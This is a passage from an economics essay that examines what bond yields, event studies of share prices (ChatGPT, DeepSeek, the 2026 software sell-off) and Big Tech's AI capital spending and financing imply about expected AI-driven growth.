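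In the current version of Caballero's paper, companies' demand for funds pushes interest rates up during the AI boom, and rates are lower only once the economy has reached the outcome with a lot of AI capital. The January 2026 version instead treated the boom as rational and emphasized that owners' savings would help pay for it. Andrews and Farboodi cite the paper for a possible explanation of falling yields, but the current version implies that rates should rise while the boom is under way.

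*How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich 2026, Minneapolis Fed) reports that weaker housing investment is, for now, offsetting the upward pressure on rates from data centers. People whose shares have risen are also spending more, which is the opposite of what a model assumes if its rates fall because shareholders are eager to save.

### When growth makes government debt safer

The remaining explanation concerns the US government's finances. Investors in Treasuries depend on future budget surpluses (taxes minus non-interest spending). Lustig, Kung and Paron argue that faster growth raises these surpluses sharply, because tax revenue grows with the economy while most spending does not.

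They use rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares official budget forecasts. If productivity grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue but saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending, such as pensions and health care. The reverse happens when growth speeds up. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of growth adds $1.3 trillion to the value of US debt, about 4% of its $32.1 trillion market value. Treasury yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points if investors took the whole gain into account.

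This estimate accounts for growth raising interest rates. If growth did not raise rates, the gain would be $2.5 trillion, so higher rates cancel about half of it.

This explanation has the advantage of needing only small changes in beliefs. Lustig, Kung and Paron report that the 10-year yield fell by 0.09 points in the fifteen days around the average release. They estimate that the yield falls by 0.7 points when expected growth rises by 0.1 points, so investors would have raised their growth forecast by about 0.013 points. In Andrews and Farboodi's standard model, investors would have to lower their forecast by nearly four times as much.

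The exact numbers are uncertain. The essay gives two figures for how much yields fall with 0.1 points of extra growth, 0.7 points and 1.01 points. All of the debt's value comes from surpluses after 2055, because the government is expected to run deficits worth $12.5 trillion in present value before then. Lustig, Kung and Paron chose the later surpluses to match today's bond prices, which assumes that the government will eventually fix its budget.

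Congress might also use the money for tax cuts. Lustig, Kung and Paron note that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s. KfW Research agrees in *The silent wager* (2026) that AI could improve US public finances, but warns that tax cuts and wasted investment would limit the effect.

This explanation works only if investors already see Treasuries as somewhat risky. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, argues that they increasingly do, and that the premium they pay for the safety of US debt has shrunk.

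Even so, the fiscal effect could not offset the rise in yields that explosive growth would cause. A 0.1-point rise in growth cannot always lower yields by 0.7 points, because a ten-point rise would then lower them by 70 points. Safer government finances can remove only the part of the yield that compensates investors for risk, perhaps a point or two. Confidence in 30% growth would raise the safe part of the yield by far more. Falling Treasury yields are therefore compatible with investors expecting slightly faster growth, but the fiscal explanation gives no reason to think they expect transformative AI.

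### Checking the models against market prices

Credit spreads offer another test. A credit spread is the extra yield that a company's bonds pay over government bonds, mostly to compensate investors for the risk of default. If Treasuries became safer while companies did not, spreads should widen. The table compares what each explanation implies when good news about AI arrives. The entries for spreads are inferences from each mechanism, except in the fiscal case, where Andrews and Farboodi state the prediction explicitly.

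| Explanation | Government bond yields | Share prices | Credit spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened households buy bonds | Fall slightly | Unclear | Probably widen |
| Households race for capital | Rise sharply | No prediction | Unclear |
| Threatened households buy AI shares | Fall | AI shares rise | Little change |
| Wealthy owners save their gains | Rise in the boom, fall later | Rise, then drop back | Unclear |
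| Growth makes US debt safer | Fall | No prediction | Widen |
| **Observed around releases that suggested faster progress** | Fell | No unusual change | No significant change |

The race-for-capital model fits the evidence worst, because yields moved in the opposite direction from its prediction. Caballero's current model also has a problem with timing. If investors expected rates to rise during the boom and fall afterward, as it predicts, short-term yields should rise and long-term yields should fall. But Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on inflation-protected bonds fell most at short maturities around the faster releases.

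Some results do not fit the fiscal explanation well. Spreads on corporate bonds did not widen around the faster releases, and the cost of insuring against a US government default for five years showed no strong pattern, even though five-year Treasury yields fell. Neither result is decisive. AI news may also have made companies safer, which would hide the change in spreads, and a government that prints its own currency is more likely to reduce its debts through inflation than to default. But inflation risk cannot explain why yields also fell on inflation-protected bonds, so the explanation by Lustig, Kung and Paron is incomplete where it attributes about two fifths of the predicted fall in ordinary yields to lower expected inflation.

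The models based on bond-buying households and on the insurance motive both correctly predict that yields fall. Chen's model also predicts that AI shares rise, but no rise appeared in Nvidia's volatile share price. Maresca's 2026 model predicts only a small fall in yields, too small to explain the measured changes, which add up to about 2.9 percentage points over the 30 releases. In the example of workers and owners, going from no expectation of AI to complete certainty lowers the rate by only 1.5 percentage points, or 3.0 if γ is 2. Workers' fears could account for the whole fall only if workers became almost certain of heavy losses, or if other news calmed them between releases.

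None of the models clearly explains why yields did not rise when progress disappointed. Credit spreads did widen around those releases, which would make sense if investors worried about companies that had borrowed heavily to build data centers. But that concern has little to do with workers' savings or the government's budget.

Data on household portfolios could help distinguish between the best-supported explanations. If Chen is right, people in jobs exposed to AI should be buying more AI shares than similar people in other jobs. If Maresca's 2026 model is right, they should be moving into safe assets and bank deposits instead. Prices alone cannot distinguish the two, because both kinds of buying would lower bond yields.

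## Share price reactions to AI news

Andrews and Farboodi found no unusual moves in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's share price around the release of new AI models. Gains at some companies may cancel out losses at others within an index, so comparing companies is a more sensitive test. If investors expect AI to move income from workers to owners, shares should rise most at the companies whose workers AI could most easily replace.

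### How an event study of shares works

An event study of shares measures the abnormal return, which is the actual return minus the return that the market's move would predict:

abnormal return = actual return − β × market return

A share's beta (β) is the percentage it usually moves when the whole market moves by 1%. If a share with a beta of 1.2 rises 3% on a day when the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is 3 − 1.2 = 1.8%. Researchers estimate beta from the months before the event, then add up the daily abnormal returns over a window of days or weeks.

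The method works only when the news is a surprise, because investors trade on expected news in advance. If AI advances through a series of widely expected releases, share prices may not jump on any one date, even if the total effect is enormous.

### The release of ChatGPT

ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 was closer to a surprise than the release of any later model. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang studied its effect on US companies in *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), which they expanded in 2024.

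The study first measured how exposed each company's workforce was to AI. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo model scored 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations as 0, 0.5 or 1 on the exposure scale described earlier. About 14% of tasks scored 1 and 22% scored 0.5. A company's exposure is the average for its employees' occupations. If half of a company's staff work in an occupation with 60% exposure and the other half in one with 10%, the company's exposure is 35%. The average across the 2,518 listed companies in the study was also 35%.

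Among the 100 largest companies, IBM had the highest exposure. Intuit, S&P Global and the manufacturer 3M also ranked high, while Starbucks, Walmart, UPS and Tesla ranked low.

Eisfeldt and colleagues then sorted the companies into five groups by exposure. Their "Artificial Minus Human" portfolio buys shares in the most exposed fifth and bets against the least exposed fifth, so its return is the difference between theirs. According to the expanded version, *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024), the portfolio earned 0.45% a day on the release date and the next ten trading days, or almost 5% in total. After adjusting for the market, the daily return was 0.44%.

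The gap showed no clear trend before the release and did not close afterward. The 2023 version put the gain at more than 9% by the end of March 2023. Part of the gain came in early March, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4. Eisfeldt and colleagues could not run an event study of GPT-4 because investors already knew it was coming.

Publishing, information and computing companies gained after ChatGPT's release, while finance and transportation companies lost. Within finance, more exposed companies still did better than less exposed ones, but in real estate they did worse, perhaps because investors expected new competitors to displace them. Exposed companies with large amounts of their own data gained the most.

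The result held when Eisfeldt and colleagues compared companies within the same industry, and when they left out the information and professional services sectors. This is some evidence that the gains came from saving on labor rather than from selling AI products. A company whose workforce was eight percentage points (one standard deviation) more exposed gained about 1.7% more over the window, or 1.4% more after adjusting for four measures of how much its products depended on AI.

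Interest rates are another possible cause of the gap. On the day of ChatGPT's release, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell signaled smaller rate increases, and the S&P 500 rose about 3%. Adjusting for five standard influences on share prices, including company size and profitability, lowered the daily gap only from 0.44% to 0.35%, so a general rally probably explains little of it. But this is one two-week episode, and other news favoring office-based companies could have contributed.

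### Whether the value came from workers

Eisfeldt and colleagues asked whether firms' owners gained because of the kind of work their employees do, and whether demand for that work then fell. Their study is the closest there is to a direct test of value moving from labor to capital. A rise in Nvidia's shares while job openings fall is weaker evidence, because the two may have separate causes.

After ChatGPT's release, occupations with one standard deviation more exposure to AI had 8% fewer job advertisements and 0.6% lower hourly wages. The declines were much larger where AI could do an occupation's core tasks, such as a proofreader's corrections, than where it could help only with side tasks. A separate 2024 draft, *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues), reports that exposed companies also became more profitable and that analysts raised their earnings forecasts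 for them.

The economist Olivier Dessaint, in *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"* (2025), points out that analysts raised their forecasts of earnings but not of sales. That pattern suggests lower costs rather than better products. He also raises two objections:

- **The measure may assume the result.** A task counts as exposed if ChatGPT can do it in half the time, which may pick out the tasks where AI replaces people rather than the ones where it makes them more valuable.
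- **One estimate is hard to believe.** The figures imply that a company loses value if AI helps its workers only with side tasks, although those workers should become more productive. Few companies are likely to be near that extreme, so the problem may lie in extrapolating too far.

The labor data also cover a period when interest rates were rising and technology companies were undoing their pandemic hiring, which could explain the decline in job advertisements. The decline remained when Eisfeldt and colleagues compared occupations within the same company, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Gregor Schubert, one of the researchers, said in a talk, the Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight 2* (May 2026), that exposed companies might also be hiring for new roles, and that most studies had so far found fairly small effects on employment.

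The gain was also small compared with what transformative AI would imply. Exposure averaged 44.5% in the top group and 26.1% in the bottom one, a gap of about 18 percentage points. Suppose a company pays its workers $60 a year and makes $12 in profit. If AI halved the time spent on that extra 18% of work and the owners kept all the savings, pay would fall by about $5.50 and profit would rise 46%. A 5% gain in share value corresponds to a lasting profit increase of 60 cents, about a ninth as much. Investors may have expected slow adoption, or expected companies to pass most of the savings on to customers because of competition.

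### DeepSeek and Nvidia in January 2025

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model. DeepSeek had reported spending only a few million dollars on the final training run of an earlier model. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and the company lost about $590 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any US company up to then. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% that day. If Nvidia's beta was 2, the market's move explains 3 percentage points of Nvidia's fall, and the abnormal return was −14%.

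Investors seem to have feared that developers would need fewer chips. The same news should have helped companies that use AI, and Zhao (2025) found in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* that US companies with high AI exposure gained 1.2% more than those with low exposure. The gap was larger for companies that were short of money, or that had proprietary information to protect and could now run a capable model themselves.

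The DeepSeek release made capable AI cheaper and more widely available, yet it caused a record loss of market value for Nvidia, the company whose shares investors most associate with AI. A forecaster who used Nvidia's share price to gauge AI progress would have got the direction wrong. The shares regained about 9% the next day, and Nvidia reached a record value of about $5.7 trillion in autumn 2026, roughly twice its value after the DeepSeek shock.

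### The software sell-off of February 2026

In early 2026, investors began to worry that AI would become good enough to disrupt software companies. Sunil (2026), in *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*, reports that the S&P 500 software and services index fell more than 26% between late January and its low in April. Traders called the drop the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), which is sold by subscription.

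One fear was that companies would use tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code to write their own software instead of renting it. The other was that AI would shrink the global workforce. Many software companies charge per user, so they would lose revenue when their customers laid people off, and job losses would lower their share prices instead of raising them.

IBM's shares fell 13% on February 23. The Economist, quoted in the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*, attributed the drop to vague worries about AI. The S&P 500 was almost exactly at its end-2025 level, although software shares were a third below their recent peak.

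IBM had the highest exposure among large companies in the ChatGPT study, where high exposure was associated with rising share prices. In 2022, investors seem to have expected AI to cut such companies' costs, but by February 2026 they saw it as a competitor for their customers. IBM's exposure may not have changed, so a high score indicates that AI matters to a company, but not whether its shareholders will gain.

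**The Citrini report.** A widely shared post by the investment research firm Citrini Research added to the alarm in February. GSFM's *AI Boom, Bust or Something Else?* calls it a "fictional dispatch from 2028". In the story, companies replace office workers with AI during 2026. Profits and share prices reach records and output per hour booms, while wage growth collapses. Consumer spending then weakens because little of the income from the extra output goes to people who would have spent it.

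The story begins with a clear case of decoupling, but an economic crisis follows. In the story, share prices rise when companies replace workers. When investors took the story seriously, however, the shares of many companies with large white-collar workforces fell.

Citrini's report cannot have started the sell-off, because software shares had been falling since late January. It contained no new data, and Citrini described it as a scenario rather than a forecast. Such a scenario can still justify a price change if it alerts investors to a risk they had overlooked, but fear spreading among traders could cause the same move.

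The Kent Clark Center, which regularly polls leading economists, asked its finance panel about the main premise of the sell-off, that an AI-driven productivity boom in services over the next five years would substantially reduce the share values of companies with many white-collar employees. Weighted by the panelists' confidence, 61% were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed. Panelist Anil Kashyap thought the Citrini story described large organizations as changing far faster than is plausible.

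Even when asked to assume a boom, most panelists could not say which way these shares would move. Competition is one reason. Suppose a company sells $100 of services, pays its workers $60 and makes $12 in profit. AI then cuts its payroll by $30, but its rivals save as much, and competition lowers the price by $35. Its workers lose $30, its profit falls to $7, and its customers receive the whole gain.

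The software index recovered to its highest level since November 2025 on October 6, 2026. Analysts had raised their forecast of the sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6%, but most of the recovery came from investors paying more for each dollar of earnings. According to *AI drives a valuation recovery in software shares* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi, the median share price of 49 software companies rose 45% between late June and early October. Their valuation multiples rose 32% and their earnings per share 8%.

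The rebound suggests the sell-off was at least partly an overreaction, but it does not prove the fear was wrong. Sunil quotes Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management, who warns that the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when new data centers could make AI coding a bigger threat to software companies.

### Shocks in autumn 2026

The closest later parallel to IBM's fall came on October 29, 2026, when Alphabet's shares dropped 13%, their worst day on record. *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026) reports that growth in Google's search advertising had slowed, partly because people were using its AI Mode, which answers questions directly. This slowdown is better evidence of disruption than the February sell-off because it appeared in a company's revenue. But the threat to Alphabet's profits came from its own AI product, and the fall in its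 shares gives no information about workers.

Intel's shares fell 29% the next day, the worst day in their history, after the company forecast weak sales of personal computers. The AI boom had hurt computer sales by making memory chips much more expensive. AI therefore contributed to the fall without replacing any of Intel's employees or products.

*AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and Nvidia 9.3% on November 5, after midterm voters backed limits on data centers. The cause was politics rather than a change in what AI could do. At a beta of 2, Nvidia's abnormal return that day was only −0.5%, which makes it look as though the news barely affected the company.

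An event study can understate how AI shares react to AI news if its market index includes many AI companies. AI-related companies made up about 44% of the index in late 2025. If they fell 8% and all other companies fell 1.6%, the index would fall 4.4%. AI shares with a beta of 1 would then have an abnormal return of −3.6% measured against the index, but −6.4% measured against the other companies. An event study of AI news should therefore use a market index that excludes AI companies.

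AI shares led another fall of 3.7% in the S&P 500 on November 20. Troise and Veiga (2026), in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, attribute the slide partly to doubts that AI companies' spending and high share values are justified. Investors were worried that AI might earn too little, whereas in February they sold software shares out of concern that it might do too much. A sharp fall in technology shares can therefore mean either that investors expect AI to transform the economy or that they doubt it will.

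### How long the rankings last

The table compares the main shocks and what happened afterward.

| Event | Immediate move | Later |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | Most exposed companies gained almost 5% on the least exposed | Gap above 9% by March 2023 |
| DeepSeek shock, January 2025 | Nvidia −17% | Record value in autumn 2026 |
| Fear of AI competition, from January 2026 | Software index −26% by April | 2026 high in October |
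| Slower search advertising, October 2026 | Alphabet −13% | Too early to judge |
| Votes on data centers, November 2026 | S&P 500 −4.4%, Nvidia −9.3% | S&P 500 slightly lower a month later |

Share prices reflect which companies investors expect to win and lose from AI, but in 2026 that ranking changed within months. Early in the year, many investors bought chip shares and bet against software shares. Between July 23 and late August, a software index rose 19% while the main chip index fell 4.9% (Cailian Press, a Chinese news agency, 2026, *Can the summer surge in US software shares last?*). By late November, the two groups had performed about equally well since January (Herbert, 2026, *Software shares survive the AI retreat*, Financial Times, in Arabic).

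The ranking also depends on how researchers measure exposure. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) measures how closely each company's share price moves with recorded use of more than 400 language models between January 2024 and April 2026. By this measure, retail is the industry with the most positive exposure. The task-based measure puts large retailers near the bottom because their employees mostly do physical work. Both measures could be right, since a retailer may benefit from AI in ways that have little to do with its employees.

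Shares whose prices moved with AI use later earned higher returns. The gap was 0.34% a week even excluding weeks with major model releases, or almost 20% a year if it continued. This suggests that investors learn about AI gradually as well as on release days, so event studies miss part of the effect. But the data cover just over two years, when AI shares mostly rose. The higher returns may also have compensated investors for risk, or investors may have valued some AI shares as insurance against losing their wages, as in Chen's model.

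Forecasters would learn most from a larger repeat of the ChatGPT pattern, with exposed companies gaining much more than 5%, keeping the gains for years and employing fewer people in the exposed jobs. One would expect a 5% gain from any useful office tool, so it is weak evidence about whether transformative AI is near.

Share prices have also been an incomplete measure because the leading AI laboratories were not listed until recently. When software shares fell in February, the losses of companies threatened by AI were visible in their share prices, but gains at Anthropic and OpenAI reached the stock market only through shareholders such as Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026 and fell 9.1% the next day. Their price may eventually show more directly how much income investors expect AI to capture, but a few weeks of trading during a sell-off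 is too little to judge by.

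## What AI investment and company valuations imply about growth

Share prices reflect what investors expect from AI, and spending on data centers reflects what the managers building them expect, because their companies lose money if AI earns too little to pay for the equipment.

### From spending to a belief about productivity

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle build most of the AI infrastructure. In June 2026, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) collected figures on the five companies' capital spending from filings and forecasts.

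| | Capital spending, five companies | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The percentages are somewhat too high because the companies also build abroad. The 2026 forecast of $690 billion now looks slightly low. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that by late October the four largest spenders expected to spend $720–740 billion that year. Their spending in the third quarter was 84% higher than a year earlier.

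Wachter and Wachter assume that companies buy equipment until the last dollar of it earns just enough to cover its wear and the return investors require. If productivity rises, equipment earns more, so companies buy more until the return falls back to its cost. In the model, the amount of equipment they want rises in proportion to productivity. A surge in spending therefore reveals how much managers think productivity has risen:

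1. AI equipment loses 25% of its value each year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced that loss, the companies owned 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion of equipment.
2. If productivity rises by a factor m, they want $620 billion × m.
3. Between 2024 and 2027, they have to replace one year's wear on the old equipment ($155 billion), buy the extra equipment (620m − 620), and replace a quarter of the larger total in each of the next three years (465m). This adds up to 1,085m − 465.
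4. Actual and expected spending over the four years is $2,452 billion, so m is about 2.7.

The 2.7 is a rough estimate. No company has published a spending forecast for 2027, and Wachter and Wachter's own estimate for that year makes up 44% of the total. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, m would be 2.4. But the calculation assumes that companies buy the extra equipment at once, although most of the spending comes late in the period. Tracking purchases and wear year by year instead gives about $2.2 trillion of equipment at the end of 2027, 3.5 times the starting amount.

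The model's "productivity" also includes the number of people working in the AI sector, so the 2.7 measures growth in the sector's size more than improvement in the technology.

Companies may also be investing because AI might raise productivity later. In the model, a 50% chance that productivity will jump by another factor of 2.7 next year makes companies want 78% more equipment now. If managers already saw such a chance, the gain they thought AI had delivered so far would be only a factor of about 1.5.

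### Growth scenarios

The AI sector produced about 3% of US output before the boom. If it grows 2.7-fold, that growth adds about 5% to GDP. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | Average per year | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 0.8 points | 8% |
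| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 2.8 points | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 8.3 points | 39% |

Only the moderate scenario follows from the spending data. The other two depend on the 50% chances, which Wachter and Wachter chose to represent maximum uncertainty. Even in the "singularity" scenario, average growth is far below the 30% a year that some economists require for transformative AI. The model also leaves out wages, so it can't show whether workers' share of income would fall.

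Wachter and Wachter use share prices to infer a 4% yearly chance of a jump in the years after 2030. Dividends on the S&P 500 were about 1% of its value in May 2026. If investors require a return of 8%, they must expect dividends to grow about 7% a year, which matches a 4% yearly chance of a 2.7-fold jump. This calculation leaves out share buybacks and counts all growth as due to AI. If buybacks were as large as dividends and 2 percentage points of the yearly growth were unrelated to AI, the chance would be about 2.3% a year.

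### The effect on interest rates and share prices

Wachter and Wachter report that in an economy AI already dominates, the safe interest rate rises by about half a percentage point and the equity premium by about three points if risk aversion is 3. In the moderate scenario, the safe rate rises by only 0.2 points and the equity premium hardly changes.

Rates rise so little because growth comes in rare, unpredictable jumps, and people keep saving in case the next one doesn't come. Wachter and Wachter also think that safer government debt, the effect Lustig, Kung and Paron describe, could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the rise. So Treasury yields might barely move even if the managers are right about AI.

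Wachter and Wachter treat share prices less consistently. In this part of the model, a claim on all future consumption costs about 50 times current consumption in every scenario, because the effects of higher growth and higher required returns cancel out. If actual shares behaved the same way, high share prices would not be evidence about growth, yet Wachter and Wachter use them to estimate the 4% chance.

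### A much smaller estimate

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu started from what AI can do instead of what companies spend. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, that it would be worth automating 23% of those within ten years, and that doing so would cut their costs by about 14%. Multiplying the three gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7% over the decade.

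Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario is almost eight times as large as Acemoglu's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. Acemoglu's estimate rises to about 1% of GDP once it includes the extra investment that AI encourages. In the moderate scenario, about one of the five extra points of GDP would go toward replacing worn-out equipment.

Acemoglu's estimate is probably too low for 2026 technology because his cost and task figures came from studies of early chatbots, before AI agents spread. But the larger estimate depends on managers being right. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the boom has appeared in investment data but not yet in productivity data.

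### Who keeps the gains

Even if AI raises productivity as much as managers seem to expect, their companies may not keep the gains. Suppose an AI system does $1,000 of work for a customer and costs $50 to run. A company with no competitors could charge almost $1,000, but several companies with equally good systems would undercut one another until the price was close to $50. The economy gains $950 either way, but the sellers keep nearly all of it in the first case and almost none in the second. Economists use the term "value capture" for the part a company keeps.

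Peterson (2026) calculated how much OpenAI and Anthropic would have to sell to justify their valuations in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* The calculation starts from the sales they reported in spring 2026, about $24 billion a year for OpenAI and at least $47 billion for Anthropic. It assumes that sales grow at a steady rate for ten years and that cash flow grows 2% a year after that.

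The table shows the yearly revenue each company would need by year ten. The stricter case assumes that investors require a 15% return and that the company eventually keeps 25% of its revenue as cash. The easier case assumes 10% and 40%.

| Company and valuation | Stricter case | Easier case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, $852 billion (March 2026) | $1.32 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| Anthropic, $965 billion (May 2026) | $1.47 trillion | $0.39 trillion |
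| Anthropic, $1.75 trillion (November 2026) | $2.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion |

The last row applies Peterson's equation to Anthropic's value at the end of its first day of trading, reported in ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). OpenAI's valuation may rise too, since in early October it was negotiating a funding round at about $1.4 trillion.

In the stricter case, about three quarters of each company's value comes from cash it would earn after year ten. OpenAI would have to generate $330 billion in cash in year ten. By the share price formula, its later cash flows would then be worth 330 × 1.02 / (0.15 − 0.02) = $2.6 trillion, or about $640 billion today.

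To justify their spring valuations, OpenAI and Anthropic would together need $2.79 trillion of yearly revenue in the stricter case. If customers worldwide spent $5 trillion a year on AI software and services, that would be 56% of all spending. In the easier case, the two companies would need 15% of that spending.

Competition could make such shares hard to reach. Peterson cites data from the cloud platform Vercel, where the amount of text OpenAI's models processed nearly doubled between June and July 2026. The value of that usage at published prices rose only about 15%, so the average price fell by roughly 40%. The data cover one month on one platform, but they show how usage can grow much faster than revenue.

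Other companies can also get some of the gain. OpenAI's GPT-5 helped the biotechnology company Ginkgo cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. Ginkgo sells the resulting product, and the two companies have not disclosed whether OpenAI receives a share.

High valuations do not require transformative AI. Even $2.79 trillion is less than 3% of today's world output, so investors could pay these prices if they simply expected two very large and profitable companies.

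Company profits can also rise without any gain from AI. Chip makers earn money from data centers whether or not the data centers pay off. Accounting changes can raise reported profits too. Between 2020 and 2025, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon began spreading the cost of their servers over more years, typically five or six instead of three or four. Wachter and Wachter estimate that this reduced the companies' combined yearly expenses by more than $10 billion. Amazon partly reversed its change in 2025 because AI was making equipment obsolete faster.

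### Spending to keep up with rivals

Inferring productivity from spending requires assuming that the investments are worthwhile for the companies as a group, which can be false in a race. Suppose the AI market will be worth $500 billion to a single winner, and five companies compete for it. If each correctly sees a 20% chance of winning, it is willing to spend up to $100 billion, and together they may spend the full $500 billion. If each thinks its chance is 40%, they may spend $1 trillion, twice what the market is worth.

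Wachter and Wachter tried to allow for this by repeating the calculation for each company as if that company expected to be the only survivor. The implied productivity gain ranged from a factor of 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. The adjustment doesn't fully solve the problem, because a company that expects to take its rivals' customers will also invest more, even if the technology stays the same.

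The risk of losing existing business can also justify spending on AI. A company that earns $100 billion a year and sees a 30% chance of losing those earnings to a rival with better AI might pay up to $30 billion a year to remove the risk. That spending might not make the economy grow at all.

### Forecasts and spending that reinforce each other

Company forecasts and investment are not independent evidence. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts based on computing power increasingly shape investment in AI. That investment then buys more computing power, which raises the next forecast. Someone who raises an AGI forecast because spending is high may be counting the same belief twice.

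Contracts between the companies have a similar effect. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on computing that OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to buy. Cloud companies also finance some of their customers. Anthropic's May funding round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had promised earlier.

According to reporting that Peterson cites, Anthropic owes at least $518 billion for infrastructure over about a decade and must pay about 80% of that regardless of how much it uses. If its sales disappointed, its suppliers could lose a major customer and part of their investment. This loop doesn't prove there is a bubble, because in Caballero's model optimism can finance enough construction to make a larger AI economy last.

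Spending may also respond slowly when beliefs change. By late October 2026, the five companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future data centers, leases and energy (Stanciuc 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). They would keep spending some of that money for years even if managers lost confidence.

### Comparison with the telecommunications boom

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than their customers soon needed. Wachter and Wachter estimate that investment in that boom peaked at about 1.5% of GDP. AI spending was just below that level in 2025 and will be well above it in 2026.

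If economists had applied the same method to telecommunications in 1999, they would have inferred a large productivity gain that the companies' revenue never justified. The technology was useful and US productivity grew quickly in those years, but nothing close to transformative growth followed. A record investment boom is therefore weak evidence of transformative growth, even when the technology is useful.

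Wachter and Wachter consider railroads a closer comparison. US track grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to a peak of 254,000 in 1916, and output per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910. Railroads abandoned about 63% of the peak mileage, but mostly decades later, when cars and highways replaced them.

AI equipment doesn't last as long as railroads. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to use for six years. If demand arrived ten years late, railroads would still be usable, but most of today's chips would be obsolete.

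Chittum (2026) notes in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that demand for AI is currently strong. Amazon believes its cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Strong demand is a better sign than building ahead of demand, although some of it comes from AI companies that are spending investors' money.

### Borrowed money

Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for their data centers from their own profits. But over the year to September 2026, the free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell 70% to $62 billion, according to Fitzgerald. In the third quarter it was negative at all of them except Microsoft.

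Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, expect companies to rely more on debt, including private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks). Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, examines how this shift changes who owns the data centers and who bears the risk. Technology companies increasingly rent data centers from landlords or finance them through separate companies that borrow the money, according to the research summary in Markus' Academy's *Data Centers*.

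Meta, for example, owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion in total. It will put in about $8 billion, outside investors will provide the other $33 billion, and Meta will then rent the buildings.

This weakens the link between spending and beliefs about growth. A lender receives the same interest whether AI doubles a company's sales or multiplies them by ten, so willingness to lend shows only that the lender expects repayment. Managers may also accept worse odds when outsiders bear part of any loss. The five companies' capital spending can also understate the boom because it leaves out much of what their landlords spend.

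Income will eventually provide a more direct test. In Wachter and Wachter's model, if equipment increases 2.7-fold, it must earn about $420 billion a year more than in 2022, after staff and other running costs, to cover wear and a 15% return. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined sales of only about $71 billion a year in spring 2026. Anthropic reportedly forecasts sales of $190–200 billion for 2028. The five companies also earn money from AI through advertising, software and other cloud customers.
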